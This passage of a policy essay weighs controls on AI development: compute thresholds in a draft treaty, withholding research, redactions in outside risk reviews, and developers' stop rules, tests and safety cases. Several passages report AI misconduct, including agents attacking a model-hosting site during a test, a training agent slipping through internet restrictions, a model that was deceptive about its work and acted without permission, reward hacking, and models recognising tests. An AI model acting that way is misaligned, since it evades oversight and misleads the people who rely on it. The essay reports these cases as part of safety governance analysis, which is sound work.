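Arms control offers some precedent for monitoring AI chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Ansari argues that AI chips need the same standard of making tampering visible, since it may be impossible to prevent.

If a member of the treaty suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the inspection needs the consent of every member of the executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, so the formal right to inspect is weakest against the two countries most able to cheat. Better technology would not fix this weakness, though a refusal would be informative and both countries would also use their own intelligence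 services.

### How the limits erode

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that if better methods cut the compute needed for a capability threefold each year, governments must monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same protection. The limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years, or after about 18 months at a sixfold rate.

The treaty lets its technical body lower the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree. This solves the legal problem of a fixed number but not the practical one, because each reduction covers more and smaller clusters, which are the hardest for governments to find.

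The limit on further training may be the first to lose its effect, since anyone can download the existing open-weight models. The reasoning training behind R1 took roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly above the treaty's limit, if each GPU-hour did as much computation as in DeepSeek-V3's training. After one year of threefold progress, the same training would take 5 × 10^22 FLOP, well within the limit.

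Distributed training weakens the rule on cluster size. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed the training limits by using many clusters, each small enough to escape registration. His main remedy is to limit memory as well as speed. A cluster's memory restricts the size of the model it can hold, so a memory limit makes small clusters much less useful for training large models. The treaty's limit of 1,280 GB serves this purpose. Rahman also recommends chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and checks on company accounts, none of which depend on spotting buildings from above.

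If a dangerous model already exists, governments would have to monitor inference as well as limit training. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Monitors could look for forbidden tasks, such as weapons design or AI research, or they could check that chips run only approved models. Both would have to cover much smaller clusters than the training rules do. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which already fits within the memory that the treaty would leave unmonitored.

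Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a dangerous model's weights inside one heavily guarded data centre and monitoring everything it does there. This might work for a model that had never left its developer.

### Whether compute measures danger

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so legislators have no good reason to think that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Small new models often outperform much larger old ones. Training compute leaves out much of what makes a model capable, such as better data, access to tools, and longer reasoning during use. It is also unclear whether a large model's compute should count when a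 small model learns from its outputs.

Later evidence mostly supports her. R1 improved a lot with a small amount of extra training, and the drug-design program that proposed chemical weapons ran on a company's own server. Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous specialised systems are, and a compute threshold for general models does not protect against them.

Her argument is weaker for general ability. No small training run has yet produced a broadly capable model, so compute still separates the models that might be dangerous from the great majority that are not. MIRI's researchers say they would rather regulate capabilities directly, but these are unknown before training. Developers can estimate compute in advance, so it is one of the few measures a regulator can use in time to prevent a run.

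How much the poor fit matters depends on what the threshold triggers. Under the EU's rule, the developer of a harmless model that crosses the line has to do some testing, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the line if it has other grounds for concern. This is close to Hooker's advice to adjust thresholds over time and combine compute with other measures of risk. The same errors are much more serious under a ban, which would block useful models that happen to be large and still allow dangerous small ones.

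### Costs, refusals and exits

The treaty would intrude on far more than the leading companies. A $10,000 training run by a university group would exceed 10^22 FLOP and need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. As chips become cheaper and governments lower the threshold, runs costing a few hundred dollars could need the same approval.

MIRI's researchers openly accept that the treaty has other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspectors could leak commercial and military secrets, investors would lose money, and a government could misuse the surveillance. They reply that a private company that built superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously. This is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because to anyone else the treaty would definitely reduce freedom in order to prevent a loss of freedom that is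 only speculative.

People could keep using existing models and benefiting from them. They would lose what later models could have done, for example in medicine, and the exceptions for specific applications would recover only part of that. Nobody can estimate this loss well, because it depends on the same unknown capabilities as the danger does.

Countries that refuse to join are a more serious difficulty. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The treaty therefore provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. The treaty could become less stable if a country doubted that others would go that far, or feared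 that they would do so on false evidence.

A member could also leave the treaty. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its chips, but a government that had decided to race might take control of its own data centres instead. At the speeds in the treaty's schedule, 100,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Destroying the chips would lengthen this to a decade or more, since the country would first have to build a chip industry. MIRI's researchers decided against destroying them because that would also end the safe use of existing models. They believe that monitoring and a credible threat of force would be enough, but they have less evidence for this than for the rest of their case.

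They concede that neither government wanted such an agreement in 2025. Their proposal is meant to be ready if a frightening event changes this.

### How much time a limit could buy

Suppose again that a dangerous capability would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. A large developer could train such a model now, but the treaty would forbid it. The table shows how long it would take before 16 H100s, or one RTX 4090 (the kind of gaming card Byrnes considers), could do the same training in one year.

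| Yearly saving from better methods | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until one gaming card is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17.0 | 30.0 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| 20-fold | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The middle column is roughly how much time the treaty could gain if governments found every covered cluster and never lowered the threshold. Successfully lowering it could gain some of the extra years in the right-hand column. Better chips would shorten the wait for a gaming card, but the treaty would also restrict work on better chips.

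The last two rows are probably too pessimistic here because they are catch-up rates, which depend partly on distilling stronger models, and under a ban there would be no stronger models to distill. The three- to sixfold rows are more realistic if research continues as before. The waits could be longer if many efficiency gains work only in large training runs.

Even then, the limits would last only about four to six years. The self-monitoring chips that would make the treaty tolerable take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, so governments would have to rely on intrusive inspections for most or all of the time the limits last. The first row shows that limiting compute gives only a short delay unless research is also limited to slow the improvement of methods, so the treaty restricts both.

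If known methods need only cheaper compute to become dangerous, as some think, a delay of this length could be worth its drawbacks. It would give the world several years for safety research and better defences before small groups could train a dangerous model. But governments would have to use the time well, because the limits would not make such a model safe.

If Byrnes is right, the approach fails, because a method that needs only a consumer chip would be far below every threshold from the day it was discovered. MIRI's researchers accept that governments might be unable to monitor ordinary computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. Chip controls might still limit the damage by preventing whoever found the method from immediately running hundreds of millions of copies, if most of the world's AI chips were in sites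 that governments could switch off.

If the sceptics are right that only the largest developers can come close to dangerous capabilities for many years, limits on computing power are less necessary but easy to enforce. Governments can monitor the few data centres that matter and ignore a university with a hundred chips. The EU and California thresholds would be mostly sufficient, with some independent check on the reported figures. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would have large drawbacks and little safety benefit.

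Some preparations are worthwhile on either of these last two views because they cost little and governments could later abandon them. Barnett recommends that governments find out where large stocks of chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. These steps don't stop any research or training, but they keep a stricter limit possible. Each year without them, more chips end up with unknown owners.

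## Withholding and restricting research

Limits on computing power stay effective for longer if methods improve more slowly. The transformer and the recipe for reasoning models have already been published and can't be taken back, but whoever discovers the next improvement can decide whether to publish it. Governments could also try to prevent the discovery by restricting research. A leading company that keeps a method secret slows its followers but can still use the method itself, whereas a ban on research would slow the leader too.

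### When publication does more harm than good

The usual term for the problem, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that true information will cause harm, or help somebody to cause it, as it spreads. Bostrom's categories include data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus; idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details; and attention hazards, which arise when somebody points out which of many known facts are the important ones.

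Machine learning research can create data, idea and attention hazards. A complete training recipe is hazardous data, and knowing that a method works can be a hazardous idea. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret but could not hide that the model reasoned well, and two Chinese companies described comparable methods four months later. Drawing attention to a published idea can also be hazardous, because useful ideas often go unused for years. Someone who announced which old paper was worth scaling up would reveal no secret but could save a competitor a long search.

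Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined when publication reduces misuse in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, often after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers shouldn't simply copy this custom, because the balance depends on several conditions:

- whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway
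- whether attackers are able to understand and use it
- how much effort defenders would put into a solution once they knew
- whether an effective solution exists
- how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it

When a software flaw is disclosed, the maker can usually write a patch and distribute it. If a company found a training method that cut the compute needed for any capability tenfold, there would be no flaw to patch. Defenders would benefit from better models, but the company could sell them access without explaining how it trained the models. An attacker with limited money would gain a great deal, because a $10 million training run would now cost $1 million. If the decision to publish depends on whether publication would help defenders more than attackers, the company should keep the method to itself unless others are about to find it.

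Withholding a method would only delay an attacker, who can wait for other improvements to make up the difference. If the withheld method reduces the resources needed by a factor of *g*, and the methods available to the attacker improve by a factor of *r* each year, the delay is at most ln(*g*)/ln(*r*) years.

| Saving from the secret method | Delay if *r* is 3 | Delay if *r* is 6 | Delay if *r* is 20 |
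|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 9 months |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |

A leak or a rediscovery would shorten these delays, so a company that hides one small improvement achieves very little. However, *r* depends partly on methods that other companies publish. If all the leading developers stopped publishing such methods, *r* would fall, and all of these delays would become longer for followers.

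The bottom row is closest to Byrnes's scenario. In that scenario, withholding research would be one of the few controls left, and it would depend on researchers who are used to posting their results online.

### Early attempts

MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep its research results private unless its staff had a specific reason to publish them. It was working on basic questions about how to build AI systems that people can understand, and it feared that the answers would also make systems more capable. It also wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without first asking whether they would be safe to share. About two years later, MIRI's leaders said the research had largely failed, and they moved their main effort elsewhere. The policy may therefore have protected nothing dangerous, and it kept outsiders from pointing out mistakes or continuing work that MIRI had abandoned.

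OpenAI temporarily withheld the full GPT-2 model. In February 2019 it published a paper on the model but released only a version with about a twelfth of the parameters, because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had already trained and released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

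The nine-month delay gave researchers time to study how well people and software could detect GPT-2's text. But nobody can say whether it prevented any harm, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to be much use to propagandists. OpenAI withheld the trained model but not the method. It had described the architecture and training objective from the start, so anyone with enough money could try to reproduce the model, and the publicity about the danger gave people a reason to do so.

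Secrecy has since become normal among the leading developers. OpenAI left the model size, training compute and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Commercial secrecy covers efficiency methods, the kind of knowledge that Shevlane and Dafoe's test suggests withholding. But companies also withhold facts that would help the public more than an attacker, such as how much compute they used to train a model.

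### Anthropic's redactions

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic shows how easily a company that withholds its methods can also withhold a warning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to a German repost of the public version, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed.

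Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," which he thought would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

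His argument is convincing for part of the material. The data on efficiency and compute that METR saw came with records of which employees were responsible for which progress. A competitor could use this to choose research projects and decide whom to hire, but a government or a hospital could not use it to protect itself.

The case for withholding analysis of bottlenecks is less clear. Governments need to know whether a shortage of chips or data will soon slow progress, because this affects how long they have to prepare. But the same analysis might also help a competitor decide where to invest. Outsiders can't judge which use matters more because they haven't seen the analysis.

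METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore couldn't weigh those interpretations against other evidence and reach their own conclusions. METR concedes that its report is not transparent about the evidence, but it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. ETV Bharat reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

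Companies don't always remove this much from outside reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The difference is probably that a study of whether agents might misbehave can leave out training methods, while a study of why training is improving is largely about them.

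An omission from Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it called more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Those two words wouldn't have helped a competitor train a better model, so the roadmap argument doesn't justify leaving them out.

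Anthropic's commercial interests also make the decision harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell how much the company would have removed for safety alone. It was about to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared, and McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one of his two reasons.

The usual compromise is to show withheld material to a trusted reader. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety and will instead give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their reasoning. Anthropic had already done some of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on a private supplement and five passages missing from the report's public version.

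How much the public learns then depends on the contract. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, agreed with OpenAI in November 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

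Mowshowitz would go further and have the US Congress obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Congress could then read the evidence without Anthropic's competitors seeing it, provided nobody leaked it. This seems better than choosing between full publication and relying on METR's judgement, because people with the power to act could check the evidence.

### The research ban in MIRI's draft treaty

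Withholding research still lets the leading developers improve their methods as fast as they can. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes restricting research to try to stop that improvement. It calls such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but argues that there is no other way to keep the agreement's compute limits effective. Its main concern is sudden gains, which would give governments little warning. It cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

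The treaty would restrict four kinds of work:

- methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train
- distributed training that could take place outside monitored sites, or that people design to evade the compute limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled (allowed under supervision) and would adjust the boundaries as the field changed. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The ban could expand to other paradigms if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, including brain-inspired AI, the research that Byrnes expects to be decisive.

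Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. But it would be hard to predict which projects would advance them. The transformer began as a machine translation project, which an official in 2017 would probably have classified as a specific application.

MIRI's researchers think that monitoring is possible because few people can advance the most capable systems.

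| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

Under the treaty, each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punished violations and received reports from people who had accidentally made a forbidden discovery. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The treaty would protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum and void any contract that required their silence. Inspectors at monitored training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had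 done illegal research.

The number of interviews would be manageable. About 310 teams could interview all 70,000 conference attendees twice a year if each team held two interviews a day for 225 working days. But a skilled researcher can lie, and an idea only in someone's head leaves no trace. MIRI's researchers concede that work on a new paradigm might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. They expect most researchers to obey the law, and suggest paying some of them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. As a more severe measure, they suggest that countries might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

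Barnett adds that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A government might also have to prove that it had no secret research programme, which is difficult even for an honest government if it won't let inspectors into its military sites. But a government that recruited well-known researchers for a secret project would find it hard to hide their disappearance from public work.

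AI systems that do research would weaken nearly all of these checks. Officials can interview human researchers and notice when they change jobs, but they can't track copies of a model this way. In the earlier example, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs could run 1,250 copies of a model, equal to a quarter of the technical staff at all the top companies combined. A ban on research would then also require governments to monitor inference.

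AI models may already contribute enough to research to weaken a ban aimed at people. The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, partly because it was not obvious in August 2025 that those models could contribute much to building superintelligence. By October 2026, METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance, although it understood that AI systems could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on their own. A ban aimed at people would therefore still slow research today, but if it left the newest models running without supervision, it would slow research less than the drafters expected.

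### The physicists and fission

Physicists faced a similar choice just before the Second World War. In January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin published the discovery that neutrons can split uranium. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, asking him not to publish on the question.

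In March, researchers in both cities found the extra neutrons. Szilard and his colleagues at Columbia University, including a reluctant Enrico Fermi, held back their papers, but Joliot-Curie's group published, and the Columbia group soon published too. In April, the French group estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. That month, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

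Secrecy worked better once the war had started. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee that reviewed papers on fission for American journals, and authors agreed to keep the sensitive ones private. Papers on plutonium stayed unpublished until 1946. Fermi and Szilard also withheld measurements showing that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be practical for building a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered, but publishing the American result would probably have corrected it.

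The case is encouraging because withholding later results had some effect even though the foundations were already public. But the physicists had advantages that AI researchers lack. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and a few editors controlled its publication. Today tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences, and anyone can put a paper or a program online within minutes. Many of the physicists were refugees who feared the same enemy, whereas AI companies compete with one another and disagree about whether the danger is real.

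Besides knowledge, building a bomb also took enriched uranium or plutonium, which only enormous factories could produce. AI chips are a similar obstacle only as long as dangerous models need large training runs. The secrecy also had a different purpose. American physicists withheld their results and then helped to build the bomb as quickly as they could. Their example supports Anthropic's policy of slowing competitors while continuing its own research more than it supports a treaty that would stop everyone.

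After the war, the United States made the secrecy compulsory through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted all information about making nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. An American ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question for many more people.

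### The price of secrecy

Sharing an idea lets other researchers find its mistakes. A person who privately believes she has found the last step to human-level AI is probably wrong, and critics could quickly show her why if she explained it. If she keeps the idea to herself, nobody can correct her, and she may frighten people for nothing. A policy of withholding research therefore needs a way for a small group of outsiders to examine an idea in confidence.

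Withholding methods also hinders independent safety research. Researchers outside the companies need to know how models were trained to find out why the models misbehave, and they can't repeat an experiment whose method is secret. It is also hard to exempt safety work from a ban, because the same method may improve both safety and capabilities. For example, Christiano and other safety researchers helped to develop training on human feedback as a way to make systems do what people want. It later made language models much better at following instructions, and so much more useful and profitable.

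Secrecy also concentrates power. If the leading companies withhold every important method, they keep their lead over universities, small firms and most governments, and the public knows less about what they could do with that lead. A treaty would avoid this danger by stopping the leading companies too, but the officials who classified research and questioned researchers would gain power they could abuse. An authoritarian government could use lists of AI researchers, and the right to interview them, to control critics.

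Withholding a dangerous method is less effective when other groups can discover it independently. Suppose ten groups find the same method, and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it. The probability that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious group decides for everyone. Groups can avoid this by agreeing on a common rule before they make the discovery, which is much easier for five large companies than for everyone who can train a small model.

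Secrecy can also reveal where to look. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that a secret project had begun and wrote to Stalin urging him to start one. Anthropic's redactions could have a similar effect, since competitors now know that the missing pages explain an acceleration worth copying. Developers and journals would reveal less if they reviewed every paper on training efficiency and delayed them all by the same number of months, because a delay would then not show which papers mattered.

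## Limits and tests for developers who scale up a known method

Keeping a method secret doesn't make a company more careful, and a published method becomes dangerous only when somebody with enough chips develops it further. In both cases, one developer has the new model before anyone else. If premise 3 of the argument for having controls ready is right, that developer may not notice that its model has gained a dangerous capability. It is less likely to miss this if it decides beforehand what to test, when to test it, and after which results it will stop.

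### Forecasts and stop rules

Limits are easiest to agree on before a training run begins, when the developer has not yet spent the money or seen a result worth selling. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt into their own policy, therefore has the developer fit a scaling law to its models' test scores and forecast how much training compute would take a model past a danger threshold.

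Suppose models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP complete 2%, 6% and 16% of a set of hacking tasks. The odds of success roughly triple with each tenfold increase in compute, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP should complete about 36%. If the developer has decided to stop at 30% until its protection improves, it can train a model with up to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer then writes a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular step. Under the template, a company committee and an outside organisation must both approve the case, and the developer may not train further than it allows.

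Forecasts work badly for abilities that appear abruptly, such as learning from the prompt, as GPT-3 did, or completing attacks with many steps. A scaling law also applies to only one method, so a developer who changes the method has to repeat the small training runs.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in August 2026, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), early evidence also suggested that its Astra model might reach the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested the model's behaviour and its own safeguards in smaller runs.

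Anthropic delayed a training run without any such incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January because it raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training them.

Developers also need a stop rule for problems that arise during a run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes one at OpenAI, where the company halts a process that triggers a security alert unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Because the rule doesn't require proof of danger, it will halt some harmless work, and a company in a hurry might be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive.

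### Tests at fixed steps

METR's template calls for a full set of danger tests whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. Effective compute that grows 30-fold a year takes about five months to quadruple. If methods improved 23-fold a year instead of sixfold, effective compute would quadruple in three and a half months. A developer that followed only the six-month rule would then let it grow about elevenfold between tests.

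Test results can understate what a model can do, because testers may not have found the best way to use it. Under the template, they should therefore try as hard as a malicious actor would with full access to the weights and code. They might fine-tune the model on harmful tasks, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. They can rule out a capability only if the model still fails at something the capability requires.

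Even this can't show how much a method invented next year will add. Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning training gave a gain equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. To allow for another gain of that size, and for fourfold growth before the next test, a developer would have to act while its models were still 40-fold below the danger level in effective compute. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, that is about 13 months of progress. Such a margin would hold back many harmless models, and the template doesn't specify how large it should be.

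The choice of what triggers new tests matters as much as the margin. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a rule that required new tests at four times the raw compute would have applied at 1.2 × 10^25. The reasoning training behind R1 added only about 5%, so the total would have stayed below both that limit and the European Union's threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's experiment, such training raised the base model's AIME score to 71.0%. If the developer had also agreed to run the danger tests when any model passed 50% on AIME, it would have had to run them partway through the training.

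In principle, a rule based on effective compute would have counted this gain too. But a developer can measure how much effective compute a new method adds only by testing the model, so it needs some quick capability tests in every run that uses a new method, however small.

Larger developers can also improve a model without a bigger pretraining run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. A rule that required tests only when pretraining compute increased would have let OpenAI skip those tests for GPT-5.

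*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets capability triggers for safeguards in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous counts as "High" and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. One that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm counts as "Critical" and needs them during development too. These triggers work only for abilities that someone thought to test for.

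### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs its own precautions because a model at this stage often uses real tools on a computer and can do damage before training ends. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases at this stage. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes the guidelines' three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

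The alignment measures are meant to keep training from rewarding the wrong behaviour. If a model gets a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, training makes it more likely to cheat again. OpenAI recommends that AI agents and human reviewers clean up the training tasks, and that graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits above which they do not proceed.

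Containment is for cases where alignment fails. The model runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to other systems. After a safety analysis, developers let partly trained versions of the model try to break out, then close the gaps these tests reveal. They also record the model's actions in storage that neither people nor the model can alter.

The monitoring system should miss few real problems, even if it raises more false alarms. For the most urgent alerts, it contacts a person on duty and pauses the run automatically.

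These precautions respond to earlier failures. Earlier that month, an OpenAI agent in training had used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access. To test this isolation, teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

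OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. The guidelines also don't cover deployment inside or outside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the guidelines would be enough, but writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice.

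### Before employees use the model

A company's employees are usually the first to use a new model for practical work, and they may give it access to private files and internal systems. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The company also monitors all internal use that involves tools.

Tests in the research stage can miss important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited group of staff had begun to use. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. The company turned the failures into new tests, began to monitor whole sequences of actions as well as single steps, and then restored limited access. Internal use can serve as a further test if it starts small, but it is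 a poor way to discover an ability that could cause severe harm on the first day of use.

OpenAI cancelled the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests found problems with its behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so the tests kept this model from the public without limiting how capable its successors would become.

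Internal use is riskiest when the model works on AI research, because it can then help build its successor before anyone understands its faults. Before a developer uses such a model internally, METR's template would require it to publish a plan for keeping alignment techniques in step with capabilities. The developer would also need a safety case showing that the model won't, for example, sabotage safety research.

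Anthropic is trying a simpler control. It now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next model's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei, its chief executive, wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to prevent a model from producing its own successor without human involvement. Two weeks may be enough for a standard set of tests, but it is short for finding failures that appear only after long use.

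### Pachocki's common limits

Each of these controls lets a company set its own standard, so a cautious company may fall behind a careless one. In the essay on perplexity that OpenAI published in November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposes limits that all frontier developers would share.

He would base them on log-perplexity and other measures. Benchmarks become less useful over time, and the abilities worth testing change from year to year, but he expects progress in pretraining to remain informative. This would hold even if AI systems took over much of the research, because log-perplexity doesn't depend on who found the improvement.

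The proposal has several parts:

- Developers find ways to compare the quality of their base models, and publish more about their progress.
- They agree on how to evaluate models in the window from about 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, and on what they will disclose.
- By the time anyone first uses such a model, they also have agreed ways for critics to attack its safety case.
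- They set a first limit and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.
- They use the same procedure to set later limits.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. He expects existing alignment checks to work less well in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested. He thinks AI will speed up safety research too, but probably not enough to make it safe to speed up pretraining as much as possible.

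OpenAI's models may be close to the window. Their log-perplexity fell by about 0.15 in 2026, to 0.76. At that rate, it would reach 0.70 about five months after the model at 0.76, and 0.68 about six months after it. The decline could slow as models approach the lowest possible error.

Unlike a compute threshold, a limit of this kind doesn't have to be lowered when pretraining methods improve. If a better method lets a developer reach 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the developer has still reached 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing as Tenobrus, who gives this as a reason to prefer perplexity to compute alone, though he isn't sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Developers can also track a model's prediction error during pretraining and stop before it reaches the limit, whereas many dangerous abilities appear only after post-training.

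On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, stated the idea more generally in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their two principles, which are that adjustable limits should govern how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each capability threshold. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the models.

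### Whether the measure can support a limit

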